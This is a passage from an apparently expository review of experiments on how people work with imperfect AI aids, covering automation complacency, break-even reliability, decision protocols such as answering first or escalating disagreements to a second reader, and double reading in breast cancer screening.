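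The table also shows that the weaker AI's advantage comes from the recruiter's extra effort. At a cost of 0.1, the recruiter examines 31 more applications in every 100 with the weaker AI and makes 0.6 fewer errors. If we subtract the cost of this effort from the value of the right decisions, the better AI has the higher net value per application, 0.935 compared with 0.910. The weaker AI is therefore preferable only to an employer who benefits from the extra effort without bearing its cost.

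The assumption that effort always leads to the right answer also matters, because it implies that a useless AI is as good as a perfect one: a recruiter with a useless AI examines every application and never makes a mistake. Dell'Acqua assumed this for simplicity and argues that the same tension would exist if effort merely improved accuracy. But people's effort has to be good enough to correct the AI, and in the experiment, recruiters working without an AI were right less often than either of the imperfect AIs.

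### Comparing the recruiters with the AI alone

In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) centres his criticism on this last point and compares each group of recruiters with its AI. The 85% AI would have been right in 85% of cases on its own, but the recruiters who used it were right in only 74%. The recruiters with the 75% AI were about as accurate as the AI itself. Collins concludes that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one, instead of trying to keep them alert.

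That conclusion fits the experiment better than it fits hiring in general. The recruiters saw only a few facts from a survey and judged a single skill. Dell'Acqua is most concerned about jobs in which people have information that the AI lacks, but his experiment gave recruiters little chance to use such information.

The interpretation of the result also depends on how accurate the decisions need to be. If an employer needs 80% of decisions to be right, the 75% AI is unreliable, and the recruiters who used it did not meet that standard either. The better AI would have met it alone, but the recruiters who used that AI would not have. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when an AI is less accurate than the people using it, because even the "bad" AI was slightly more accurate than the recruiters.

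For every 1,000 applications, recruiters with the weaker AI made 31 more right decisions than recruiters without an AI, but they also took nearly three hours longer. Recruiters without an AI might have made some of the same gains if they had spent 30 seconds on each application instead of 20. No group was told to do this, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the AI's information and how much from the extra time.

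Collins also points out that the instructions described the two imperfect AIs differently. They said the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Either the wording or the stated accuracy might have made recruiters more careful. If it was the wording, an employer could describe a good AI more modestly and get the extra attention without the extra errors. Collins doubts that a new experiment would again find a difference in accuracy between the groups, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to reappear.

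The experiment is better known than its evidence justifies. In a passage that Collins quotes, Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* says that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with the high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI, but the difference was not significant.

### Complacency and divided attention

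Long before modern AI, psychologists were studying how automation makes people inattentive. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system looked for malfunctions. They had to notice any malfunction it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

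After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the system's failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. The researchers called this complacency. It disappeared when people only had to watch for malfunctions, which they did very well whatever the system's reliability.

These results suggest that low reliability is not enough to keep people alert. Participants became complacent when reliability was steady, even if it was low, and changes in reliability kept them alert. The difference between the two kinds of session also suggests that inattention is partly a way of coping with too much work. A radiologist with a long queue of scans may be more like the busy participants than like those who had only one thing to watch.

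*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) describes a later flight experiment that measured attention directly. In it, 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no alerts, one had perfect alerts, and two had alerts that were 60% reliable. The errors were mostly false alarms in one of these last two groups and mostly missed failures in the other, and the pilots in both knew which kind to expect.

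When they had little else to do, every group caught every failure. When a failure happened while they were inspecting a target, the results were very different:

| Alerts | Failures caught under high workload |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Perfect | 100% |
| 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 42% |
| 60% reliable, mostly misses | 58% |

The pilots with unreliable alerts would have done better to ignore them. Eye tracking showed that during quieter periods, pilots whose alerts often missed failures spent 19% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots who had no alerts. Wickens and colleagues found that this extra attention did not help them catch failures.

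Under high workload, pilots who heard many false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with perfect alerts. They then spent several more seconds checking that the alert was real. Each failure lasted only 30 seconds, so they often responded too late. Each group had only about ten pilots, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

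Misses can be worse than false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe tested warnings about nearby aircraft that were right 75% of the time. Student pilots judged conflicts more accurately and flew better when the system made four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each. So two AIs with the same overall accuracy can affect their users quite differently.

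### How accurate an aid has to be

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of such experiments to find out how reliable an aid must be to help. They collected 35 comparisons between people with and without an imperfect aid, from 20 studies (16 by a later count). They scored each comparison from −2 to 2, depending on whether people did significantly worse or better with the aid, and fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a margin of error from 63% to 77%, and below that point an aid was more likely to hurt than to help.

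Researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration later needed such a figure to decide whether to show more air traffic controllers the warnings of a program that predicts when aircraft will come too close. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis, but removed studies that didn't properly compare an aid with no aid, added three others, and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their break-even point was 65%, but the margin of error ran from 39% to 72%.

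Rein and colleagues also found that only two of their 12 studies showed any harm from the aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks. Without these two studies, there would have been no break-even point.

The kind of task seems to matter more than a few points of reliability. In one of the studies that Rein and colleagues used, people only had to search for targets on a screen, and an aid that was right 67% of the time helped them a great deal. In another, people were also flying a simulated aircraft, and an aid that was right 60% of the time did great harm when it caught every failure but also sounded an alarm in 80% of the cases without a failure.

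In these studies, "reliability" means the share of all cases the aid gets right, including those where it correctly gives no alarm. An aid can therefore easily seem reliable when problems are rare. One aid in the data was right 95% of the time but caught only 40% of the targets, and most of its alarms were false. The air traffic program was above the break-even point when Rein and colleagues counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, and below it when they counted none. A hospital that wanted to apply the 70% rule would therefore have to decide how many obviously healthy patients to include in the count.

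The break-even point also depends on how good people are without the aid and how well they can tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who makes a judgement, sees an AI's answer and then decides. It assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are independent:

accuracy = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *h*)*ar*

Here *h* is the person's accuracy alone and *a* is the AI's. The person gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one with probability *w*, and a wrong answer for the AI's right one with probability *r*. If we set the result equal to *h*, we get the point at which the AI makes no difference:

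*a* ÷ (1 − *a*) = *h* ÷ (1 − *h*) × *w* ÷ *r*

Anna, the doctor from the earlier example, is right 80% of the time. If she is equally likely to accept wrong advice and right advice, the AI must be right 80% of the time before it helps her. If she is half as likely to accept wrong advice, 67% is enough, and if she is a quarter as likely, 50% is enough. A doctor who is right 90% of the time and half as likely to accept wrong advice needs an AI that is right 82% of the time. Wickens and Dixon's 70% is an average over people, tasks and habits that differ in all these respects, so it is a poor guide to any particular process.

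General distrust doesn't move the break-even point. If people's willingness to accept right advice and wrong advice falls by the same proportion, the ratio of *w* to *r* stays the same.

### People adjust too little

Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people automated aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time and compared people's performance with the best possible. The 85% and 96% aids made people more accurate, but the 60% aid didn't. However, people came close to making the best possible use of the 60% aid and fell well short of that with the other two.

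This is less contradictory than it sounds, because a 60% aid can help very little. Suppose Anna combined her own evidence perfectly with an aid that only answers yes or no and errs independently of her. Under a standard model of such judgements, a 60% aid would raise her accuracy from 80% to just under 81%, and an 85% aid would raise it to about 89%. People who give little weight to every aid will therefore lose almost nothing with the 60% aid but a lot with the 85% aid.

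So people who handle a weak AI well may simply be treating it as they treat every AI. *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* found something similar in simulated baggage screening with an aid that was 93% reliable. Of the models it compared, the one that best matched people's results assumed that they accepted the aid's answer half the time, at random.

An experiment with generative AI also suggests that people adjust only partly to an AI's accuracy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans watched an AI make ten attempts at drawing diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and participants saw a summary of the failures. They then bid for the chance to use the AI themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

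| Failures seen | Average bid | Value if the AI fails at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 30% | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 50% | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The value of using the AI fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants undervalued the best AI a lot and the worst AI only a little, much as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did. Some of this may have been sensible, because participants had to write their own instructions and may have expected to write them badly. Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference. If that result holds more widely, people will not necessarily be more suspicious of an AI that makes mistakes no person would make.

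### How people find out that an AI is weak

A hospital could tell its doctors that an AI is often wrong, let them find out from experience, or fail to notice the problem. How carefully the doctors check its answers probably depends on which of these happens.

Telling people how accurate an AI is influences their estimate of its accuracy, but they don't simply believe the figure. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people used an aid that was right 75% of the time. Some were told that it was 60% reliable, others 75% and others 90%. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated the aid, while those told 90% estimated its reliability more accurately. Correctly stating an AI's accuracy can therefore lead people to undervalue it. This does little harm if the AI is weak, but it could waste much of the benefit of a good one.

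People can also learn from experience if they find out soon enough when the AI was wrong. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined earlier studies and found that people verify an aid's output more often when the aid performs worse. They seemed to react more strongly to an aid that misses problems than to one that raises false alarms, though the difference could be due to chance. Schuler's overall finding is some of the best evidence that people scrutinize an aid more when it is less reliable. But it is about how often people check, and the drone pilots show that checking more often may not make people more accurate.

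In Schuler's experiments, participants looked for threats in images with an imperfect aid while keeping a moving target under control. They learned after each image whether the aid had been right, and gradually changed how often they checked it. Telling them the aid's accuracy in advance made them adjust only slightly faster. They also accepted some extra errors in finding threats so they could spend more time on the moving target. A person who checks less may thus be making a reasonable choice about their workload, even if it harms the decision their employer cares about.

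Zhang and colleagues found that a useless aid can slow people down even when they get feedback. Students sorted shapes into two categories, sometimes with an aid that was right 82% of the time and sometimes with one that was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Each aid had its own picture, and the students learned the right answer after every trial. They still took longer with the 50% aid than with no aid. When the researchers mixed aids of different reliability at random, the students' performance depended less on an aid's overall reliability and more on whether its current suggestion was right. Someone who uses several AI tools in one day may similarly lose track of which ones to distrust.

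Most doctors don't get such quick feedback. They may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment were told the AI's accuracy and had eight practice rounds with immediate feedback, so their extra care with the weaker AI may be close to the most an employer can expect.

If the AI's errors stay hidden, people have no particular reason to be more careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study that gave radiologists ten correct suggestions about mammograms before mixing in wrong ones. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, down from 82.3%.

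Recent experiments with weak and strong AIs mostly find that people are more accurate when the AI is more accurate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect lies with help from either a strong model or one barely better than chance. The measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen true statement, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

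| | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Weak model | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People made the strong model's judgements worse and did not significantly improve on the weak model's. If the weak model made participants think harder, the effort didn't help them much, perhaps because lies are hard to detect even with careful checking. In the effort model too, a person's scrutiny can make up for a poor AI only on tasks that the person can do.

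Doctors in a simulated diagnosis task were only slightly less accurate with a less reliable AI than with a more reliable one. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung diseases with a conversational AI that made wrong suggestions either rarely or more often. The doctors were right in 97.5% of cases with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one. They had up to 90 seconds to study each case before seeing the AI's answer and chose from only three diagnoses, which probably made its errors easier to catch. No group worked without an AI, so the doctors might have done just as well by themselves.

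An AI that is inaccurate overall can still help people if it gives them useful answers to choose from. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model's preferred answer was right on only 46 of 122 questions on which it had low confidence. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on those 46 questions, and it didn't fall on the other 76, where it may have risen slightly. But when people saw the model's outputs directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The model was equally inaccurate in both cases, so the difference came from what people saw.

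Reliability can also change while people are using an AI. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) re-analysed a chess experiment in which the AI's advice got worse partway through. The players did much worse at first, then partly recovered as they adapted. The data cover only ten trials after the change, so the players might have recovered further with more time. Even so, if a faulty software update made a hospital's AI less reliable, many patients could be affected before the doctors became suspicious.

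Liu also re-analysed an experiment in which people judged works of art with an AI's help. The participants who coped best with wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. They seem to have distrusted the AI in general instead of recognising its mistakes.

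## Experiments that vary the protocol

People adjust only a little when an AI is less accurate, but an organisation that has to work with an imperfect AI can change the rules for using it, such as when people see its answer and what happens if they disagree. A rule that stops people from accepting the AI's wrong answers may also stop them from accepting its right ones, so experiments on such rules should measure the two effects separately.

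### The effect of wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues measured how much wrong advice can harm doctors' diagnoses. Their trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

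These doctors averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

The averages also cover the three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

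But no group in this trial worked without an AI, so some of the 14 points could be help that the doctors missed rather than harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that included a no-AI baseline. Correct advice made a right decision ten times as likely (presumably this refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold). Incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline, so wrong advice can do harm.

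Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have replied to Qazi and colleagues that wrong information from any source has a similar effect. The trial can't rule this out, because nobody received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. In the breast screening study described earlier, second readers were better at correcting a wrong first reading when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague. If the reply is right, hospitals need good rules for all second opinions more than they need special warnings about AI. The source could still matter, because a colleague's mistake affects that colleague's patients, while an AI may repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

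The mammogram study from *Augmentation or erosion?* also included less experienced radiologists. Of the 40 suggestions that its 27 participants saw after the ten correct ones, 12 were wrong. The last column below combines the other two in proportion to the number of right and wrong suggestions:

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy over all 40 |
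|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The AI alone was right in 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. The two less experienced groups would therefore have done better by copying it every time. They rejected about a fifth of its correct suggestions and accepted many of its wrong ones. A better protocol would have to make them accept fewer wrong suggestions without making them reject many more correct ones.

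### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think for themselves before relying on an AI's advice, which they called cognitive forcing. One made people answer before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. According to the summary in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), people often followed even wrong suggestions unless the software included such a step. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that most reduced their tendency to follow wrong suggestions.

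Answering first has done less well in later experiments with doctors. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) reports two that compared the orders directly. In one, 14 radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 knee MRI scans. In the other, 44 people at a university hospital's medical school classified 20 heart traces.

| | Doctors' first answers | AI alone | Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI | Doctors who saw the AI first |
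|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% |
| Heart traces | 54% | 70% | 66% | 82% |

The radiologists who answered first gained almost nothing from the AI. They may simply have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given. To see what such reluctance does, suppose that a person answers yes/no questions and accepts the AI's right and wrong answers equally often. The earlier formula for someone who takes an AI's advice then shortens to

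final accuracy = *h* + *s* × (*a* − *h*)

where *h* and *a* are again the accuracy of the person and the AI alone, and *s* is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. The higher *s* is, the closer the final accuracy gets to the AI's. For a doctor who is right 80% of the time alone, the formula gives:

| | With an AI that is right 90% of the time | With an AI that is right 60% of the time |
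|---|---|---|
| Doctor adopts the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements | 86% | 68% |
| Doctor adopts it in 20% of disagreements | 82% | 76% |

Reluctance to change an answer therefore hurts accuracy when the AI is better than the doctor and helps when it is worse. In both experiments the AI was more accurate than the unaided doctors, so anything that reduced its influence was likely to look bad. Neither experiment shows which order would be better with an AI less accurate than its users.

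The formula doesn't explain everything. Doctors who saw the AI's answer before writing down their own classified 82% of heart traces correctly, more than either the AI or the doctors managed alone. They must have recognised many of the AI's mistakes, even without having written down an answer first.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using a language model. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with help from a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the others gave their own first. In both groups, the AI then produced a table comparing the two analyses and criticising each diagnosis, and the doctors could discuss it with the AI.

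Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources only, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87%. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

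Everett and colleagues could see how the AI changed individual decisions by the doctors who answered before consulting it. Although the AI was more accurate than the doctors, consulting it lowered their score for the diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases. It raised the score in 52 cases and left it unchanged in 83.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, used the same cases but gave doctors an ordinary language model. Those doctors did not improve significantly, even though the model did very well alone. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to their structured procedure, since the AI alone performed about equally well in both trials. Their explanation is plausible, but the trials used different doctors and graders, so other explanations remain possible.

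Answering first also created a problem, because the doctors had to paste their answers into the AI, and its analysis then tended to resemble theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's output 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but 3% of the time when the AI went first. An AI that has read the doctor's opinion is a poor check on it, because the two are then more likely to make the same mistake. A hospital that wants independent opinions would have to hide the doctor's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the doctor.

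### Using the AI as a final check

A person can also finish the whole task before seeing the AI's suggestions. Kraft and colleagues tested this with eight professionals who mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of patients. For two recordings, the scorers had the AI's suggestions from the start. For another two, they scored the whole recording by hand, then reviewed it with the AI's suggestions. In each pair, the AI explained its suggestions for only one recording.

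The AI was not accurate enough to work alone. Its developers had tuned it to miss few arousals, leaving people to reject the false alarms. On the four full-night recordings, between 27% and 40% of its suggestions were false.

The final check worked best when the AI explained its suggestions. The scorers then matched individual arousals about 30% better than with unexplained suggestions. Using the AI as a final check also made the total count of arousals more accurate. But final checks and explanations both took more time, and most of the scorers preferred to have the AI from the start, which was faster.

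It isn't clear how much of this came from the protocol. Each arrangement used a different patient's recording, and the AI did better on some than on others:

| Arrangement | Arousals the AI found | False suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Final check, with explanations | 95% | 40% |
| Final check, without explanations | 85% | 37% |
| From the start, without explanations | 82% | 27% |
| From the start, with explanations | 75% | 32% |

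The most successful arrangement used the recording in which the AI missed the fewest arousals, so an easier recording could explain part of its success. Kraft and colleagues also used the hospital's own scoring as one of their standards. The AI had been trained on that scoring, so people who followed the AI would tend to agree with that standard for this reason alone.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, found that explanations can make clinicians trust an AI more, including when its recommendation is wrong. Explanations help people catch errors only if wrong answers come with less convincing explanations than right ones.

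### Sending disagreements to a second person

In the protocols so far, the person who sees the AI's answer also makes the final decision. Cabitza and colleagues compared these protocols with one in which nobody sees the AI's answer at all. They looked at five procedures:

| Procedure | What happens | Human judgements per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | A doctor decides alone. | 100 |
| AI first | A doctor sees the case and the AI's answer together, then decides. | 100 |
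| Answer first | A doctor answers, sees the AI's answer, then decides again. | 200 |
| Second doctor | A doctor answers without seeing the AI's answer. If the AI agrees, the answer stands. If not, a second doctor, who sees neither answer, decides. | 126 to 139 |
| AI alone | The AI decides. | 0 |

The second-doctor procedure is the one that Anna, Ben and the AI followed in the earlier example. Cabitza and colleagues call it displacement, because it moves the AI out of the doctor's sight. They applied the procedures to the knee scans and heart traces and to two further tasks. In one of these, 16 orthopaedists looked for fractures in 18 X-rays of the spine. In the other, 256 specialists and trainees judged up to 90 short videos of the bowel. Accuracy was as follows:

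| | Knee MRI | Heart traces | Spine X-rays | Bowel videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI first | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Answer first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second doctor | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |

The second-doctor procedure had the highest accuracy in three of the four tasks, although its lead on the X-rays could be due to chance. But escalation works only if the person who receives the case is good enough to settle it. On the heart traces, the procedure was less accurate than the AI alone. The participants classified only 54% of the traces correctly without help, so a second opinion from another participant was often wrong too.

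The X-ray results are the most encouraging for having people answer before they see the AI's answer. The AI was slightly less accurate than the orthopaedists, but they improved from 79% to 88% after seeing its answers, so they must have been fairly good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But with only 18 images, it's hard to know whether they would do as well on others.

In these studies, Cabitza and colleagues simulated the second reader with answers that participants had already given. They picked one participant's answer at random, compared it with the AI's, and used another participant's answer if the two disagreed. Because the answers are real, the simulation captures how often doctors make the same mistakes. But a real second reader would know that every case on their list was disputed, and might take more care or start guessing which answer the AI had given.

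Cabitza and colleagues also use the formula from the Anna and Ben example to calculate the expected accuracy if all errors are independent. It predicts 87% for the knee scans and 88% for the X-rays, both within about a point of the simulations. For the bowel videos it predicts 89%, but the simulation gave 85%. The doctors and the AI agreed on 74% of the videos, but would have agreed on about 68% if their errors on yes/no questions had been independent. They were probably making some of the same mistakes, which this procedure cannot catch.

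A similar formula for answering first includes a third number, which measures how well people judge when to follow the AI. It fits much less well. With the figures Cabitza and colleagues report, it misses the observed accuracy by 7 to 12 points in three of the four tasks. A hospital can therefore reasonably estimate how accurate the second-doctor procedure will be if it knows how accurate its doctors and the AI are separately and how much their errors overlap. But if doctors will see the AI's answer, the hospital has to test what they do with it.

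The extra human work accounts for little of the gain. On the knee scans, the procedure needed 32 second readings per 100 cases and raised accuracy from 76% to 87%. Without an AI, the same number of second readings on randomly chosen cases would have raised accuracy to only about 78%, assuming independent errors.

The AI was at least about as accurate as the doctors in all four tasks, so none of the tasks tested a much weaker AI. Cabitza and colleagues calculate that if doctors are right 85% of the time, an AI that is right only 70% of the time is enough to raise the final accuracy to 90%. Random double reading with the same number of extra readings would give about 87.6%. Both figures again assume that all errors are independent.

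### Making the AI's answers easy to check

A second reader is expensive, so it would be better if the first could spot the AI's mistakes. This should be easier if the AI has to show where in the evidence its answer comes from. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit, but its staff must first check that the creditor has met the legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case, and the files average about 55 pages.

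These checks often fail. The court rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects that should have ruled out any judgment.

The AI works through the requirements one at a time. It finds the relevant pages and picks out quotes and tables, and the software discards any that it can't locate in the original file. The AI then writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the passages it relied on. This check stops the AI from relying on invented evidence, but the AI can still overlook a page or draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine quote.

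Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students and randomly gave half the work to students with the AI and half to students without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. With the AI, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 12.8 seconds less to check it, a saving of about a quarter. The results for five of the seven requirements were:

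| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the AI did better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but the differences are small and could be due to chance. When the AI was right, the students mostly followed it, including in cases that unaided students got wrong. When it was wrong, they caught most of its mistakes, but unaided students tended to judge more of those cases correctly. Citations therefore didn't eliminate automation bias, though the gains from right advice were larger than the losses from wrong advice.

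A debtor most needs the reviewer to notice defects. Students with the AI found 17 of the 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for more than the complaint allowed, while students without it found 11. Students with the AI found 12 of the 19 defective addresses, compared with 13 for those without it, and each group found only three of the six gaps in the chain of ownership. Most of the improvement in overall accuracy came from rejecting fewer valid cases.

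Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI helps most where checking an answer is faster than finding it. The largest gains were on requirements that involve searching many pages for a date, an amount or an address. This AI was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement, so the experiment doesn't show whether citations would make a weaker AI safe. They might, since a wrong date is as easy to check as a right one. But an AI that often overlooks the decisive page would leave the reader with nothing to check.

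In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the answers were much harder to verify. Seeing GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points on the questions that the model got right. On those it got wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points and could be due to chance. Overall, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. About two thirds of the improvement came from the 38% of questions that the model got right.

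Each suggested answer came with a short explanation. People tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right. On tedious questions, some used a suggestion to avoid the work, so a wrong one could leave them worse off. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by turning a long text into one specific claim to look for.

The same study tried giving people only part of each question. The AI split a question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, left about a fifth to people, and then combined the results. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts, but fell by nearly 42 points on graduate-level science questions. There were few questions of each kind.

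Dividing the work made no difference on questions about whether someone was being deceptive. The AI had broken conversations down by topic, such as gardening advice, and never asked people whether anyone seemed to be behaving suspiciously, so they had no chance to correct its mistakes about deception.

The study also tested deferral, in which people take over when the AI is unsure. Over 952 questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the best deferral rule raised this to 69.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deferral could help only on the 8.9% of questions where a majority of people were right and the AI was wrong. The rules missed most of these questions because the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence did not predict its accuracy.

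### Pooled results and the cost of reviewers' time

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people with an AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform either one alone when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better.

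This second finding supports Ferrario and colleagues, because it suggests that an AI can help people who are more accurate than it is. It fits the idea that people are better at judging when to follow an AI if they know the task well. But the finding is an average over many tasks, and an AI that is less accurate than its users may still meet the standard the task demands. The orthopaedists' AI, for example, was only one point less accurate than they were.

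Liu and colleagues' 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found no complementarity on average. According to Medical Economics, doctors with an AI did no better than the AI alone. The article attributes this partly to people's tendency, strongest among highly trained experts, to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. That tendency would often be an advantage with an unreliable AI.

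These averages provide little evidence about escalating disagreements to a second reader. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues included, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the results mostly describe the "AI first" and "answer first" procedures. Evidence for or against escalation has to come from other work, such as the simulations by Cabitza and colleagues and the trials of double reading in cancer screening.

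Average accuracy also doesn't account for reviewers' time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took an average of 631 seconds when doctors saw the AI first and 688 seconds when they answered first. Excluding the six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions raised the second average to 723 seconds, which made answering first about a minute and a half slower per case, with no gain in accuracy.

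Escalation also takes extra time, but it prevented errors. In the four tasks that Cabitza and colleagues studied, the second-doctor procedure needed about three to four extra readings for each error it prevented, compared with doctors working alone. For the knee scans, it made 11 fewer errors per 100 cases with 32 extra readings. The trade-off would be different for a hospital willing to use the AI alone, because the procedure needed 132 human readings per 100 cases and made only seven fewer errors than the AI.

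Cabitza and colleagues counted judgements rather than time. A doctor who has just read a scan may need only seconds to compare their answer with the AI's, so answering before seeing the AI's answer probably takes less than twice as long as reading the scan once. A second doctor has to read the scan from the beginning, and the cases on which the first doctor and the AI disagree are likely to be harder than average. The 32 extra readings could therefore add more than 32% to the time the hospital spends.

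## Trials and registry studies in cancer screening

So far, the case for sending disagreements to a second doctor rests mostly on calculations and simulations, but breast cancer screening provides better evidence. Many European programmes already have fixed rules for what happens when two radiologists disagree, and cancer registries later show which cancers the radiologists missed. Researchers have fitted AI into these rules in several ways, and the largest study covers more than 460,000 women.

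### How double reading works

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German procedure. Each woman has four mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and two radiologists read them independently. If neither sees anything suspicious, she gets a normal result. If at least one does, both discuss the images with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls her for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan and perhaps a biopsy.

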